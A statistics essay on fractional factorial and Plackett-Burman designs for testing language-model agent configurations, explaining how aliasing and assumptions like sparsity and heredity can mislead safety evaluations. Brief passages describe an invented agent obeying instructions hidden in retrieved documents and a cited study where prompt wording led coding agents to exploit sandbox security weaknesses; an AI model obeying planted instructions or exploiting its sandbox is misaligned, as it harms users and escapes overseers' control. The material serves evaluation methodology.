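They rejected one-factor-at-a-time testing because it would miss a case in which retrieval and the stop hook help only together. Their fractional design can detect such an interaction but cannot attribute it, because the retrieval and stop hook interaction (RS) shares an estimate with the validator and memory interaction (XM). RX likewise shares an estimate with SM, and RM with SX. The published means for the eight combinations give an estimate of -0.010 for RS + XM, about the size of the main effects of the validator (+0.011), memory (+0.008) and the stop hook (-0.008). Pooling the published spreads gives each estimate a standard error of about 0.009, so only the effect of retrieval, -0.037, stands out from noise.

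Ho and colleagues then added a ninth combination, S+X+M, on the grounds that the main effects predicted it would score best and the fraction didn't include it. But on the validation tasks, the main effects predict a higher score for X+M (0.930) than for S+X+M (0.923), because the stop hook's effect is slightly negative. X+M was already in the fraction and had the highest score of the eight, 0.921, while S+X+M scored 0.911. On ten harder tasks, S+X+M did slightly better than X+M (0.783 against 0.768), but the difference is within the variation between runs. Only three of the original eight combinations ran on those tasks, too few to estimate the four main effects.

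Results from the same eight combinations were much clearer for OpenFOAM, a fluid simulator, in a single run of 30 tasks. The stop hook raised the score by 0.168, and no other main effect exceeded 0.007. The three merged pairs of interactions, calculated from the published scores, are all 0.017 or smaller. Unless large interactions cancelled each other out, resolution IV was enough to identify the one aid that mattered.

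For a third simulator, LAMMPS, which models molecules, Ho and colleagues used six combinations that don't form a balanced fraction. Memory was on in every combination except the one with no aids. They report that memory had the largest effect on a DeepSeek model, +2.13 on a ten-point scale, followed by retrieval at +1.55. But the memory figure is the average score of the five combinations with memory, each of which includes at least one other aid, minus the score of the agent with no aids. Even without any interactions, it includes 60% of retrieval's effect, 80% of the stop hook's and 40% of the validator's. A least-squares fit of all four effects gives about +1.2 for both memory and retrieval, so the data don't support ranking memory first. The comparison mixes main effects with each other, which a design of resolution III or higher would have prevented.

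Neither study measured safety. No published safety evaluation appears to have used a fractional design to vary system prompts, tools and retrieval. One of the closest is *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025), which tested all 24 combinations of its retrieval methods and model settings. It scored the quality of the chatbot's answers about workplace safety, not unsafe behaviour by the model. It also used the same system prompt throughout, so it could not show whether the effect of retrieval depends on the prompt.

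## Plackett-Burman designs and partial aliasing

The number of runs in a regular two-level design must be a power of two. Eight runs can test at most seven factors, so a tester with eleven factors needs 16 runs even at resolution III. In 1946, Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman of the British Ministry of Supply published designs for run counts that are multiples of four, including one that fits eleven factors into 12 runs. *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?* (Box and Bisgaard, 1992) traces these designs to the wartime development of an anti-aircraft proximity fuse, which required engineers to study many variables.

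Plackett and Burman wanted to estimate main effects as precisely as possible from few runs, and they assumed interactions were negligible. Their 12-run design does this very well when that assumption holds. Testing eleven settings one factor at a time also takes 12 configurations, but it would need six times as many responses for the same precision.

### Building the twelve runs

Suppose the invented agent gains four more settings: H, a filter on its output; J, requests in a language other than English; K, a limit on the length of replies; and L, a second agent that reviews its plans. (The letter I is taken by the column of +1s.) The signs below, with + for +1 and - for -1, come from the 12-run design in *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (Xu, Phoa and Wong, 2008). The last two columns are not from the paper and are included for the example that follows.

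| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | J | K | L | AC | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | - | + | + | + | - | - | - | + | - | - | 5% |
| 2 | + | - | + | + | + | - | - | - | + | - | + | + | 65% |
| 3 | - | + | + | + | - | - | - | + | - | + | + | - | 5% |
| 4 | + | + | + | - | - | - | + | - | + | + | - | + | 65% |
| 5 | + | + | - | - | - | + | - | + | + | - | + | - | 5% |
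| 6 | + | - | - | - | + | - | + | + | - | + | + | - | 5% |
| 7 | - | - | - | + | - | + | + | - | + | + | + | + | 5% |
| 8 | - | - | + | - | + | + | - | + | + | + | - | - | 5% |
| 9 | - | + | - | + | + | - | + | + | + | - | - | + | 5% |
| 10 | + | - | + | + | - | + | + | + | - | - | - | + | 65% |
| 11 | - | + | + | - | + | + | + | - | - | - | + | - | 5% |
| 12 | - | - | - | - | - | - | - | - | - | - | - | + | 5% |

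The 12-run Plackett-Burman design can be built from its first row. Each of the next ten rows is the previous row shifted one place to the left, with the sign that drops off moved to the right-hand end. The twelfth row is all minuses.

Every column has six pluses and six minuses. Box and Bisgaard suggest checking pairs of columns. Opposite the six pluses in any column, every other column has three pluses and three minuses, and the same is true opposite the six minuses. For any two settings, each of the four combinations therefore appears in three runs. When the tester compares the six runs with retrieval to the six without it, the main effects of the other ten settings cancel.

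### One third of every interaction

Interactions do not always cancel out of the main-effect estimates. The AC column has the same sign as the D column in eight runs and the opposite sign in four (runs 1, 3, 4 and 12). The average of their product is (8 - 4)/12 = 1/3, so the estimate of D contains a third of the AC interaction. The AC and B columns match in only four runs, so AC enters the estimate of B with a coefficient of -1/3. The AC column matches the A and C columns in six runs each, so the interaction drops out of those two estimates.

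Statisticians call this partial aliasing, and a short count helps explain why the fraction is always a third. For any three factors, let x be the number of runs in which all three are high. Each combination of levels for any two factors occurs in three runs, so four of the eight three-factor combinations occur x times each and the other four occur 3 - x times. The products of the three columns therefore sum to 8x - 12. Dividing by the 12 runs gives -1, -1/3, 1/3 or 1 for x = 0, 1, 2 or 3.

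Full aliasing would require x to be 0 or 3, which cannot happen in a design with a fourth factor. If it did, the 12 runs would fall into four groups of three, with the first three factors fixed within each group. The fourth factor could be balanced against those three only if it were high in exactly half the runs of every group, which is impossible with three runs per group.

The estimate for any setting therefore contains its own main effect plus or minus a third of every two-way interaction between other settings. (The coefficient is a third if interactions are defined with the factor of one half, and a sixth if they are not.) With eleven settings, the ten others form 45 pairs. *Graphical Aids for the Analysis of Two-level Non-regular Designs* (Tyssedal and Niemi, 2011) gives the same count. If all 45 interactions were 2 points in size, the error in one estimate would typically be about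 4.5 points if their signs were random, and 30 points if they all contributed with the same sign.

Experimenters still tend to read the results as main effects alone. Chang and Li (2026), in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, describe a study that used all eleven columns to look for factors that affect the properties of a drug carrier, and fitted only main effects. They also prove that their own estimator is unbiased for a main effect defined as a contrast over the 12 tested configurations. That definition includes any aliased interactions, so the proof does not show that the estimator is unbiased for the effect averaged over all 2,048 configurations.

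### A 30-point interaction

The failure rates in the table come from a rule under which the agent fails on 65% of requests if it has both the persona and the tools, and on 5% otherwise. The other nine settings have no effect. Adding the tools raises the failure rate by 60 points with the persona and doesn't change it without the persona. The interaction is half the difference between those two effects, or +30 points. The main effects of the persona and the tools are also +30 points each.

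| Setting | True main effect | Estimate from 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A: persona | +30 | +30 |
| B: safety instruction | 0 | -10 |
| C: tools | +30 | +30 |
| D: retrieval | 0 | +10 |
| E: memory | 0 | -10 |
| F: confirmation step | 0 | -10 |
| G: long conversation | 0 | +10 |
| H: output filter | 0 | -10 |
| J: non-English requests | 0 | +10 |
| K: length limit | 0 | -10 |
| L: reviewing agent | 0 | -10 |

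These errors are dangerous because they look reasonable. The safety instruction, the confirmation step, the output filter and the reviewing agent all seem to prevent failures, while long conversations and foreign languages seem to cause them. With 100 independent responses per configuration, the standard error of each estimate would be about 1.8 points, so all nine false effects would pass an ordinary significance test.

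Aliasing can also hide or reverse a real effect. If memory raised the failure rate by 10 points, its estimated effect would be zero. If memory raised the rate by 5 points, the estimate would be -5 points, and the tester would recommend turning memory on.

A regular design would have put the whole interaction in one column. In the eight-run design for seven settings, where E = AC, the estimate for memory would be +30 and the other four inert settings would show zero. A regular 16-run design for eleven settings would add the 30 points either to one main effect or to one of its four spare columns, where it would affect no main effect. The 12-run design has no spare columns, and it spreads the interaction over nine main effects as 10-point errors, whose squares still add up to 30². Nine errors of 10 would be safer than one of 30 for a tester who acts only on effects above 20 points, but worse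 for one who acts on anything above 5.

The pattern of this spreading across the estimates can hint at active interactions. As Tyssedal and Niemi point out, one active interaction shifts the estimates for all the inert factors by the same amount, apart from noise, and it would be an odd coincidence for nine settings to have equally strong effects. With two active interactions, the estimates for inert factors that belong to neither fall into two groups, and with three the groups become hard to make out.

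Even in the one-interaction case, the 12 results alone cannot show that the interaction exists. A mean and eleven main effects can reproduce any 12 numbers exactly, so an agent with eleven separate effects of the sizes in the right-hand column would have given the same failure rates. Here the tester can rule out that explanation because it predicts an impossible failure rate of -55% for one of the untested configurations. With smaller effects, all the predicted rates might be possible, and the tester would have to prefer the one-interaction explanation because it needs fewer effects.

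### A heat treatment with the wrong sign

The same thing happened in a published experiment on metal castings repaired by welding. Hunter, Hodi and Eager (1982) used the 12-run design to study how seven factors affect the logarithm of a casting's fatigue life. Xu and colleagues recount that the original analysis identified factor F, with an effect of +0.92, and more weakly the heat treatment D, with an effect of -0.52. (These are double the published regression coefficients.) Earlier work had found that the heat treatment acted in the opposite direction. According to *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (Wu, 2017), the experimenters suspected an interaction between D and E but thought they could not test for it with this design.

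Ten years later Hamada and Wu reanalysed the data and found an interaction between F and G of -0.92. The estimate for D includes a third of this interaction, about -0.31, more than half of D's apparent effect. The remaining -0.21 is about 1.4 standard errors from zero, so the heat treatment may have done little or even had a small effect in the expected direction. A model with F and FG explains 89% of the variation, compared with 59% for F and D.

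This reanalysis was possible because D and FG are only partially aliased. Their columns differ in four runs, so the data can distinguish the two effects, provided that few others are active. In a regular design that aliased D with FG, no analysis could separate them. Hamada and Wu also narrowed the search using effect heredity, an assumption about which interactions are plausible.

### Generalised resolution

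In the 12-run design no product of three columns is constant, so there are no three-letter words to count, but every such product leans one way, with eight runs of one sign and four of the other. Deng and Tang (1999), in *Generalized Resolution and Minimum Aberration Criteria*, extended resolution to cover this case. Let r be the smallest number of columns whose product is not evenly split between +1 and -1, and let ρ be the largest average, ignoring sign, that any product of r columns has. The generalised resolution is

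R = r + (1 - ρ)

The 12-run design has r = 3 and ρ = 1/3, so R = 3.67. A regular design has ρ = 1, so R equals its ordinary resolution. The whole-number part of R indicates which effects are aliased, and the decimal part measures how far the worst aliasing is from complete.

A value of 3.67 can make the design seem closer to resolution IV than it is. At resolution IV, main-effect estimates contain no two-way interactions, while here each estimate can contain 45. Generalised resolution depends only on the largest coefficient in absolute value, not on how many coefficients there are. Xu and colleagues describe a criterion that also reflects their number. It amounts to summing the squares of all the coefficients with which two-way interactions enter the main-effect estimates.

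| Design | Generalised resolution | Two-way interactions in each main-effect estimate | Size of each coefficient | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 factors, 8 runs, regular | 3.00 | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| 7 factors, 12 runs, Plackett-Burman | 3.67 | 15 | 1/3 | 11.7 |
| 7 factors, 16 runs, regular | 4.00 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 11 factors, 12 runs, Plackett-Burman | 3.67 | 45 | 1/3 | 55 |
| 11 factors, 16 runs, regular | 3.00 | 3 or 4 | 1 | 36 |

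The regular designs in the table are the best of their size. With seven settings, going from 8 to 12 runs improves both measures, and going to 16 removes the aliasing between main effects and two-factor interactions. With eleven settings, the better design depends on the measure. The 12-run design limits how much any one interaction can bias a main effect estimate, while the 16-run design has less aliasing overall.

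### All eight combinations of any three settings

The count that produced the one-third coefficients also shows that every combination of settings for any three factors occurs at least once, because x and 3 - x are each either 1 or 2. Box and Bisgaard checked all 165 ways of choosing three columns from the eleven and found all eight combinations in each, four of them once and four twice. Statisticians say the design projects onto any three factors as a full factorial, or has projectivity 3.

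Cheng (1995), in *Some Projection Properties of Orthogonal Arrays*, considered two-level designs with at least four factors in which the four level combinations of every pair of factors appear equally often. He proved that if the number of runs is not a multiple of eight, any three factors appear in all eight combinations. This covers designs with 12, 20 and 28 runs. By contrast, Tyssedal and Box (1996), in *Projective Properties of Certain Orthogonal Arrays*, show that regular designs with as many factors as they can hold always have projectivity 2, so some sets of three factors have missing combinations.

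In the eight-run design, persona and tools were never on together without memory, which misled the tester. In the 12-run design, they are on together in runs 2, 4 and 10, and only run 2 has memory. The agent fails on 65% of requests in all three, so the tester can see that memory isn't needed for the failures.

Four settings have 16 possible combinations. Any four columns of the 12-run design contain 11 of these, with one appearing twice, and miss the other five. For example, no run has the persona, the safety instruction, the tools and retrieval all on. Cheng shows that the tester can still estimate all four main effects and all six two-way interactions if interactions of three or more factors are negligible and no other factor matters. The model then has 11 unknowns, counting the mean, and the design has 11 distinct configurations to estimate them from.

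A design can include a combination of settings without showing that the combination caused a failure. Suppose the agent fails on 65% of requests when persona, tools and memory are all on, and on 5% otherwise. Run 2 is the only run with all three on, so only it would have a high failure rate. The tester could rule out any single setting or pair of settings as the whole cause, because each pair that is on in run 2 is also on in two other runs. The main-effect estimates would not help identify the trio, because they would be +10 percentage points for all six settings that are on in run 2 and -10 for the other five. Those six settings form 20 trios. Ten of the trios are also on together in some other run, where the agent fails on only 5% of requests, so the other ten could each explain the result. So could some combinations that require a setting to be off, such as persona and tools without a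 long conversation.

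## Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity: the assumptions that make aliased results readable

When Hamada and Wu reanalysed the casting data, they traced the odd result for heat treatment to an interaction without running any new tests. They had to make assumptions about effects in general to do this, and Wu writes that the analysis used three. Effect sparsity means that few of the possible effects are large. Effect hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-way interactions, two-way interactions larger than three-way ones, and so on. Effect heredity means that an interaction is large only if the main effects of the factors in it are large too. A tester who reads an aliased estimate as a main effect relies on the same assumptions, usually without saying so.

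### What each assumption claims

In *Analyzing Two-Level Fractional Factorial Experiments for Possible Dispersion Effects*, Box and Meyer (1984) postulated sparsity, meaning that a small proportion of effects are "active" and the rest are "inert". In *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs*, Box and Meyer (1985) suggested, based on published fractional experiments, that between 15% and 45% of effects are active. At the top of that range, about three of the seven estimates in an eight-run design would reflect active effects.

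Box and Meyer also described factor sparsity, in which only a few factors matter but those few may interact in any way. Their example is a Japanese railway company's welding experiment, which tested nine factors in 16 runs. The company had assumed that only four of the 36 two-way interactions could matter. They thought such guesses unreasonable, because an experimenter who doesn't yet know which main effects matter can hardly know which interactions do. If factor sparsity holds and the design's resolution is higher than the number of active factors, the experimenter doesn't have to guess. Only the drying period and the welded material clearly changed the average weld strength, so the 16 runs could be read as four repeats of a full experiment on those two factors.

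Some textbooks and reference works use "sparsity of effects" to mean hierarchy, the claim that main effects and low-order interactions dominate. Either property can hold without the other. If each of an agent's seven settings moved the failure rate by 5 points and no settings interacted, hierarchy would hold but the main effects would not be sparse. If the agent's only active effect were a three-way interaction, its effects would be sparse but hierarchy would fail.

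Wu compares a main effect to a first derivative and an interaction to a second derivative, which gives a reason to expect hierarchy in a physical process. If the response is smooth and the experimenter changes two factors by small amounts, halving both changes roughly halves the main effects and quarters the interaction. The argument requires small changes, but an agent either has a mailbox or doesn't. The argument also fails near an optimum, where the slope is close to zero and the response depends mostly on curvature.

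Heredity entered the analysis of aliased data with Hamada and Wu's *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing* (1992). They required at least one active parent. Chipman (1994), in *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors*, named this weak heredity and used "strong heredity" for the stricter rule that both parents must be active. Chipman treated both as prior probabilities, meaning probabilities that an analyst assigns before seeing the data:

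| Active parents | Strong heredity | Weak heredity | Relaxed weak heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | p | p₃ | p₃ |
| one | 0 | p₁ or p₂ | p₁ or p₂ |
| neither | 0 | 0 | ε, a small number |

Each entry is the probability that the interaction is active. The relaxed version matters because no amount of data can overturn a prior probability of zero. Chipman mentions relations in atmospheric science of the form Y = A·exp(BC). Taking logarithms gives log Y = log A + BC, which has an interaction between B and C but no main effect of either.

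Whether heredity holds can depend on how the experimenter codes the levels. In the phishing experiment on Gemini 3 Flash, the user prompt had almost no main effect but a large interaction with the system prompt. With codes of -1 and +1, only the system prompt looks active, so the interaction satisfies weak heredity but not strong. With codes of 0 and 1, the user prompt's coefficient is 14.6 and both parents look active. Chipman shows that weak heredity has this problem in general, since shifting the codes can turn a model with one parent into a model with two. Strong heredity avoids it because a model that contains both parents still contains both after the shift.

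### From a large estimate to a large main effect

In the eight-run design for the invented agent, the estimate for memory was +8 points. The argument that memory therefore raises the failure rate has these steps:

1. The estimate for memory is too large to be noise. (Observation)
2. It is the sum of 16 effects: the main effect of memory, three two-way interactions, and twelve interactions of three or more factors. (Algebra of the design)
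3. Few effects are active, so a single one of the 16 probably accounts for most of the sum. (Sparsity)
4. Lower-order effects tend to be larger, so that one is more likely to be the main effect than any particular interaction. (Hierarchy)
5. Interactions need active parents, so those whose parents look inert drop out. (Heredity)
6. Therefore the main effect of memory is large.

The conclusion is false, since memory has no effect in this example. Step 5 removes the interaction of retrieval and the confirmation step, because both estimates were zero. Strong heredity also removes the interaction of the safety instruction and long conversations. But the persona and the tools both have large estimates, so their interaction, which is the real cause, remains a candidate.

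The ambiguity extends to the other two estimates. The persona, the tools and memory form the word ACE, so the main effect of each shares an estimate with the interaction of the other two. Three estimates of +8 could come from three main effects, or from any two of those main effects plus their interaction. All four explanations use three effects and satisfy strong heredity, so neither sparsity nor heredity can distinguish them. The remaining assumption is hierarchy, and a tester who relies on it will wrongly choose the three main effects.

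*Principles and Guidelines for Experimental Design*, part of the manual for the statistics program JMP, advises using at least twice as many runs as effects likely to be significant. The experiment on the invented agent meets this standard exactly, with eight runs and four active effects (the fourth is the safety instruction). But the rule only concerns the number of effects, so it doesn't help with the difficulty here, which is identifying the active ones.

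We also need to assume sparsity to conclude from a small estimate that a factor is inert, because two active effects can cancel each other. This happened for specificity in one half of the web-fetching experiment on Granite.

Chipman gives formulas for the number of models heredity allows. Seven main effects and 21 two-way interactions make 28 possible effects, and a model can include or omit each one. The first column below comes from those formulas, and the second counts only models with at most three effects.

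| Rule | Models of any size | Models with at most three effects |
|---|---|---|
| no heredity | 268,435,456 | 3,683 |
| weak heredity | 49,162,689 | 442 |
| strong heredity | 2,350,602 | 85 |

Strong heredity alone leaves over two million candidate models, and a tester has only eight results to choose between them. Sparsity shortens the list far more, and a tester who assumes both has only 85 models to compare. In a regular design, some of these will still fit the results equally well, like the explanations of the three +8 estimates.

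### The Hamada-Wu procedure

With partial aliasing, competing models usually fit differently, so it is worth searching through them. Hamada and Wu's procedure alternates between main effects and interactions:

1. Fit the main effects and keep the active ones.
2. Add as candidates all two-way interactions with at least one active parent. Choose among the old and new effects by how much each improves the fit.
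3. Reconsider all the main effects, since some may look different with an interaction in the model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen effects stop changing.

Wu prints the twelve log lifetimes from the casting experiment, so anyone can follow the search. Factor F has the largest main effect and alone explains 45% of the variation. If only F is kept, weak heredity allows the six interactions that involve F. The largest of these in magnitude is FG, estimated at -0.92, followed by EF at -0.17. Adding FG raises the share of variation explained to 89%. The experimenters had suspected DE instead, but F and DE together explain only 49%.

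The main effects then need another look, because all of them except F and G are partially aliased with FG.

| Factor | Estimate from main effects alone | After removing the share of FG |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.33 | +0.02 |
| B | +0.29 | -0.01 |
| C | -0.25 | +0.06 |
| D (heat treatment) | -0.52 | -0.21 |
| E | +0.15 | -0.16 |
| F | +0.92 | +0.92 |
| G | +0.18 | +0.18 |

The apparent effects of A, B and C almost vanish. As with the eleven-setting agent, one interaction accounts for several apparent main effects. With a standard error of about 0.15, F is the only remaining estimate clearly different from zero, so the search stops.

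G is one of those unclear estimates, so only one of FG's parents is clearly active. An analyst who required strong heredity would have excluded FG and probably kept the misleading result for heat treatment.

The procedure can miss an interaction that has no active parents. Suppose the eleven-setting agent fails on 35% of requests when the persona and the tools are both present or both absent, and on 5% otherwise. Each setting raises the failure rate by 30 points at one level of the other setting and lowers it by 30 at the other, so both main effects are zero and the interaction is +30. In the 12-run design, the estimates for the persona and the tools are zero, and those for the nine inert settings are +10 or -10. If the tester keeps all nine as active, weak heredity admits 54 of the 55 two-way interactions and excludes only persona × tools. If the tester decides that no main effect is large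 enough to keep, the procedure stops without identifying any effects.

A Bayesian analysis with a relaxed prior can avoid this mistake because it keeps the parentless interaction as a candidate. How readily the analysis selects that interaction depends on ε, and industrial experiments give some idea of what value to use.

### How often the assumptions hold in industry

In the MIT doctoral thesis *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li (2006) analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey published the results as a journal article the same year. They found that 41% of main effects and 11% of two-way interactions were active, and that the median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-way interaction.

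In *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, Weese, Ockuly and colleagues compare these figures with their own. They studied experiments that fit a curved surface to the response, usually to find the best operating conditions. Their sample covered 263 responses from 134 papers published between 1990 and 2014. They counted an effect as active if its p-value was below 0.05. By this test, 58% of main effects and 21% of two-way interactions were active. When each effect was divided by its standard error, the median main effect was 3.7 times as large as the median interaction.

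Li and colleagues asked how often an interaction is active given the state of its parents, whereas Weese and colleagues started from the active interactions and asked how many of their parents were active.

| Active parents | Interactions of this kind that were active (Li and colleagues) | Share of all active interactions (Weese and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| both | 33% | 65% |
| one | 4.5% | 30% |
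| neither | 0.48% | 5% |

The columns are roughly consistent. If main effects are active independently at Li's rate of 41%, the middle column implies that 70% of active interactions have two active parents, 28% have one and 2% have none. Weese's figures are a good argument for weak heredity, because requiring strong heredity would exclude about a third of the active interactions, while requiring weak heredity would exclude one in twenty.

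Interactions did not reliably weaken the effects of their parent factors, either. In the sample of Weese and colleagues, about 28% of interactions had the same sign as both parents' main effects, and about 28% had the opposite sign to both. In the rest, the two main effects had opposite signs.

At these base rates, it is risky to read a resolution III estimate as a main effect. If effects were active independently at Li's rates, 58% of the estimates in the eight-run design would contain at least one active main effect or two-way interaction, and the main effect would be inert in 30% of those. The risk is lower for the largest estimates, because interactions tend to be smaller than main effects. But it is higher than average for the memory estimate, because the persona and the tools both look active. That raises the probability of an interaction between them from 11% to 33%, not far below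 the 41% for a main effect of memory.

Li's rates can also serve as Chipman's prior probabilities, with ε = 0.0048. In the example where the persona and the tools have no main effects, either a single interaction or nine main effects can reproduce the twelve failure rates exactly. The prior probability of the single interaction is about 400,000 times that of the nine main effects without interactions, because nine active settings would usually come with many active interactions. A tester would do better here to favor the single interaction, which is the sparser explanation, even though it violates heredity.

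The percentages depend partly on how experimenters chose and reported their work. Weese and colleagues warn that their sample includes only published experiments with complete data. In 48 of the 134 papers, the experimenters mentioned an earlier screening experiment. Screening would have removed some inert factors, which may help explain why more main effects were active than in Li's data. Weese and colleagues also fitted surfaces without three-way interactions, so their results don't support ignoring those interactions at resolution IV.

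The number of effects counted as active also depends on the significance test. Half of the responses came from experiments with 20 runs or fewer, where only fairly strong effects can pass. A language model evaluator who collects 1,000 independent outputs in each of eight configurations, with a failure rate near 10%, would find any effect above about 1.3 percentage points significant. Many more effects might then count as active, even though the number large enough to matter to an operator would be the same. An evaluator would therefore do better to define an active effect as one large enough to change a decision.

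Scientists have long disagreed about when it is safe to assume that interactions are absent. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to 1935. R. A. Fisher, who developed factorial experiments for agriculture, held that changes to any complicated apparatus or industrial process must always be treated as potentially interacting. Many British clinical trialists instead assume that the treatments do not interact, and use factorial trials to answer two questions in one trial. One such trial tested streptokinase and aspirin in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. It included all four combinations of the two drugs, so the researchers could check the assumption, and the effects on vascular deaths appeared to be additive. A tester who runs a resolution III fraction cannot check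 for all the two-way interactions in this way, and has to justify the assumption on other grounds.

The industrial figures are a reasonable guide for a casting or a chemical process. They are a weaker guide for language models, because changing a prompt or tool is often a large step and an instruction can change how the model treats the rest of its input. For example, the web-fetching results on Granite showed neither sparsity nor a clear hierarchy.

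## Conjunctive and rare failures

Two drops in Granite's call rate account for nearly all of its seven seemingly irregular effects in the web-fetching experiment. The original operation lowered the rate by about 24 points, which affects only the operation's own main effect. The combination of all three original parts lowered it by another 46 points, which contributes about -11 points to each of the seven effects. Any failure that needs several conditions at once contributes to both main effects and interactions in this way.

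### Several settings at once

Suppose the invented agent fails on 40% of requests when the persona (A), the tools (C) and retrieval (D) are all on, and never otherwise. The expression (1 + a)/2 equals 1 when the persona is on and 0 when it is off, so multiplying three such expressions gives 1 only when all three settings are on:

failure rate = 40 × (1 + a)/2 × (1 + c)/2 × (1 + d)/2

= 5 × (1 + a + c + d + ac + ad + cd + acd)

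Each coefficient is half an effect, so all seven effects are +10 points. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, uses products like these to prove that every function of such codes has exactly one expansion of this kind, so no other set of effects could produce the same eight failure rates.

If a failure needs m settings and then occurs at rate p, the same expansion gives 2^m - 1 effects of size p/2^(m-1). The last column below uses another of O'Donnell's results, that the squared coefficients add up to the variance across configurations.

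| Settings needed | Number of equal effects | Size of each if p = 40% | Share of variation due to main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 points | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 67% |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 43% |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 27% |
| 5 | 31 | 2.5 | 16% |

If the failure occurs only when a setting such as the safety instruction is off, that setting's term becomes (1 - b)/2. This changes the signs of some effects but not their sizes.

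Strong heredity holds for this pattern, since every interaction has active parents. Hierarchy fails, because the three-way interaction is as large as any main effect. Effect sparsity also fails, but Box and Meyer's factor sparsity holds because only three of the seven settings matter. The main effects also understate how much an operator could gain by turning off one setting. When all three are on, turning off any one of them cuts the failure rate from 40% to zero.

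A tester who studies only these three settings and runs the half with I = ACD tests the configuration with everything on and the three with a single setting on. The failure rates are 40%, 0%, 0% and 0%, so each main effect is estimated as (40 + 0)/2 - (0 + 0)/2 = +20 points, twice its true size. The half with I = -ACD contains the configuration with everything off and the three with two settings on. All four rates are zero, so every estimate is zero and the tester sees no sign of the failure.

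Even the half that includes the failure leaves its cause unclear. If any two of the three settings were enough for a 40% failure rate, the same four configurations would again give 40%, 0%, 0% and 0%. The estimates of +20 would then be correct, because the main effects would be +20, the two-way interactions zero and the three-way interaction -20. The two rules give different results for the three untested configurations with two settings on, where the failure rate is 0% if all three settings are needed and 40% if any two are enough.

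The eight-run design for seven settings contains every combination of persona, tools and retrieval once. Only run 8 has all three on, and it also has the other four settings on, so all seven estimates are +10 points. Each estimate reflects exactly one of the seven true effects. For example, the interaction of persona and retrieval is attributed to the safety instruction, and the three-way interaction to the confirmation step, so both safeguards look harmful.

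If the failure instead needed persona, tools and memory, which form the word ACE, the tester would get three estimates of +20 and four zeros, since those three settings are on together in runs 6 and 8. With the generator E = -AC, they would never be on together, and none of the eight runs would show a failure. A design of resolution R contains every combination of any R - 1 settings, so only a failure that needs at least R settings can be missed this way.

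### Exactly one of two settings

An agent can also fail because two settings don't match. Imagine that a retrieval system marks documents as untrusted in either an old or a new format, and that the system prompt describes either the old or the new format. When the two differ, the agent obeys instructions hidden in the documents on 40% of requests, and when they match it never does. Writing u and v for the two formats, the failure rate is

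40 × (1 - uv)/2 = 20 - 20uv

The interaction is -40 points and both main effects are zero, because changing either format reverses the effect of the other. Only one effect is active, so sparsity holds, but hierarchy and both forms of heredity fail.

A third, inert setting appears to cause the whole 40 points if its column is -uv, and to prevent the failures if its column is uv. Confidence intervals don't protect against this error. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) includes a simulation with a true main effect of 1 and an aliased interaction of 0.5. One version of the estimate was too high by 0.5 and another was too low by 0.5, and the confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.5% of the time.

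Geneticists have studied this problem because pairs of genes can affect disease in the same way. *GAMETES*, which describes software for simulating such cases, calls an interaction "pure" if none of the genes has a main effect and "strict" if no smaller group of them predicts the disease. A failure that occurs when an odd number of three settings are on is both pure and strict, because only the three-way interaction has an effect. *An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* notes that tests of single genes cannot find pure interactions.

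Those tests average over the other genes, as a main effect does. One-factor-at-a-time testing does not, so it would detect an effect here. Starting from two old formats, the tester would see the failure rate rise by 40 points when either one changed. By adding the two increases, the tester would predict an 80% failure rate for an agent with both new formats, but that agent never fails.

There is some evidence that patterns close to this one occur outside simulations. *Interaction models matter* reports a search for pairs of genes that affect body mass in rats. More pairs passed the significance threshold under an exactly-one model than under the usual product model, and only 16 passed under both. The models differ here because each gene has three genotypes. When each factor has only two levels, the product column already captures the exactly-one pattern, so a tester who estimates interactions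 separately from main effects will find it.

### Either setting alone

When either of two settings is enough for a failure, the agent is safe only if both are off. For persona and tools, the failure rate is

40 × [1 - (1 - a)/2 × (1 - c)/2] = 30 + 10a + 10c - 10ac

The main effects are +20 points each and the interaction is -20, because adding the second setting does no further harm. The table compares this with the other patterns for two settings. Its last column gives the estimated effect of memory in the eight-run design, where E = AC and memory has no true effect.

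| The agent fails on 40% of requests when | Persona | Tools | Interaction | Estimate for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both are on | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| exactly one is on | 0 | 0 | -40 | -40 |
| at least one is on | +20 | +20 | -20 | -20 |

If turning on any one of three settings is enough to cause failures, a tester who runs a half fraction can see many failures without finding their cause. One half fraction contains the three configurations with a single setting on and the one with all three on. The agent fails on 40% of requests in all four, so the settings appear to make no difference.

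### Which patterns real mechanisms suggest

Some conjunctions follow from the definition of a failure. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of refusals by agents, combined neutral, safety-reinforced and tool-encouraging system prompts with the presence or absence of tools. An agent without tools can't make an unsafe tool call, whatever its system prompt. If a prompt adds e points to the rate of unsafe calls when tools are present, it adds nothing when they are absent, so its main effect and its interaction with tools are both e/2. Every other setting's main effect likewise equals its interaction with tools. A tester who counts only tool calls therefore learns little by varying whether the agent has tools, and would usually do better to leave them on and use the runs for something else.

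An agent that has a tool often misuses it only when something also prompts it to. *Invitations to Search* (2026) tested coding agents in sandboxes that contained security weaknesses, using 37 system-prompt conditions and seven models. Some sentences led agents to exploit the weaknesses, but nine of the kinds of manipulation tested did not. The agents always had tools, so the experiment shows that the prompt matters when tools are present, but it does not test whether the failures also depend on having tools.

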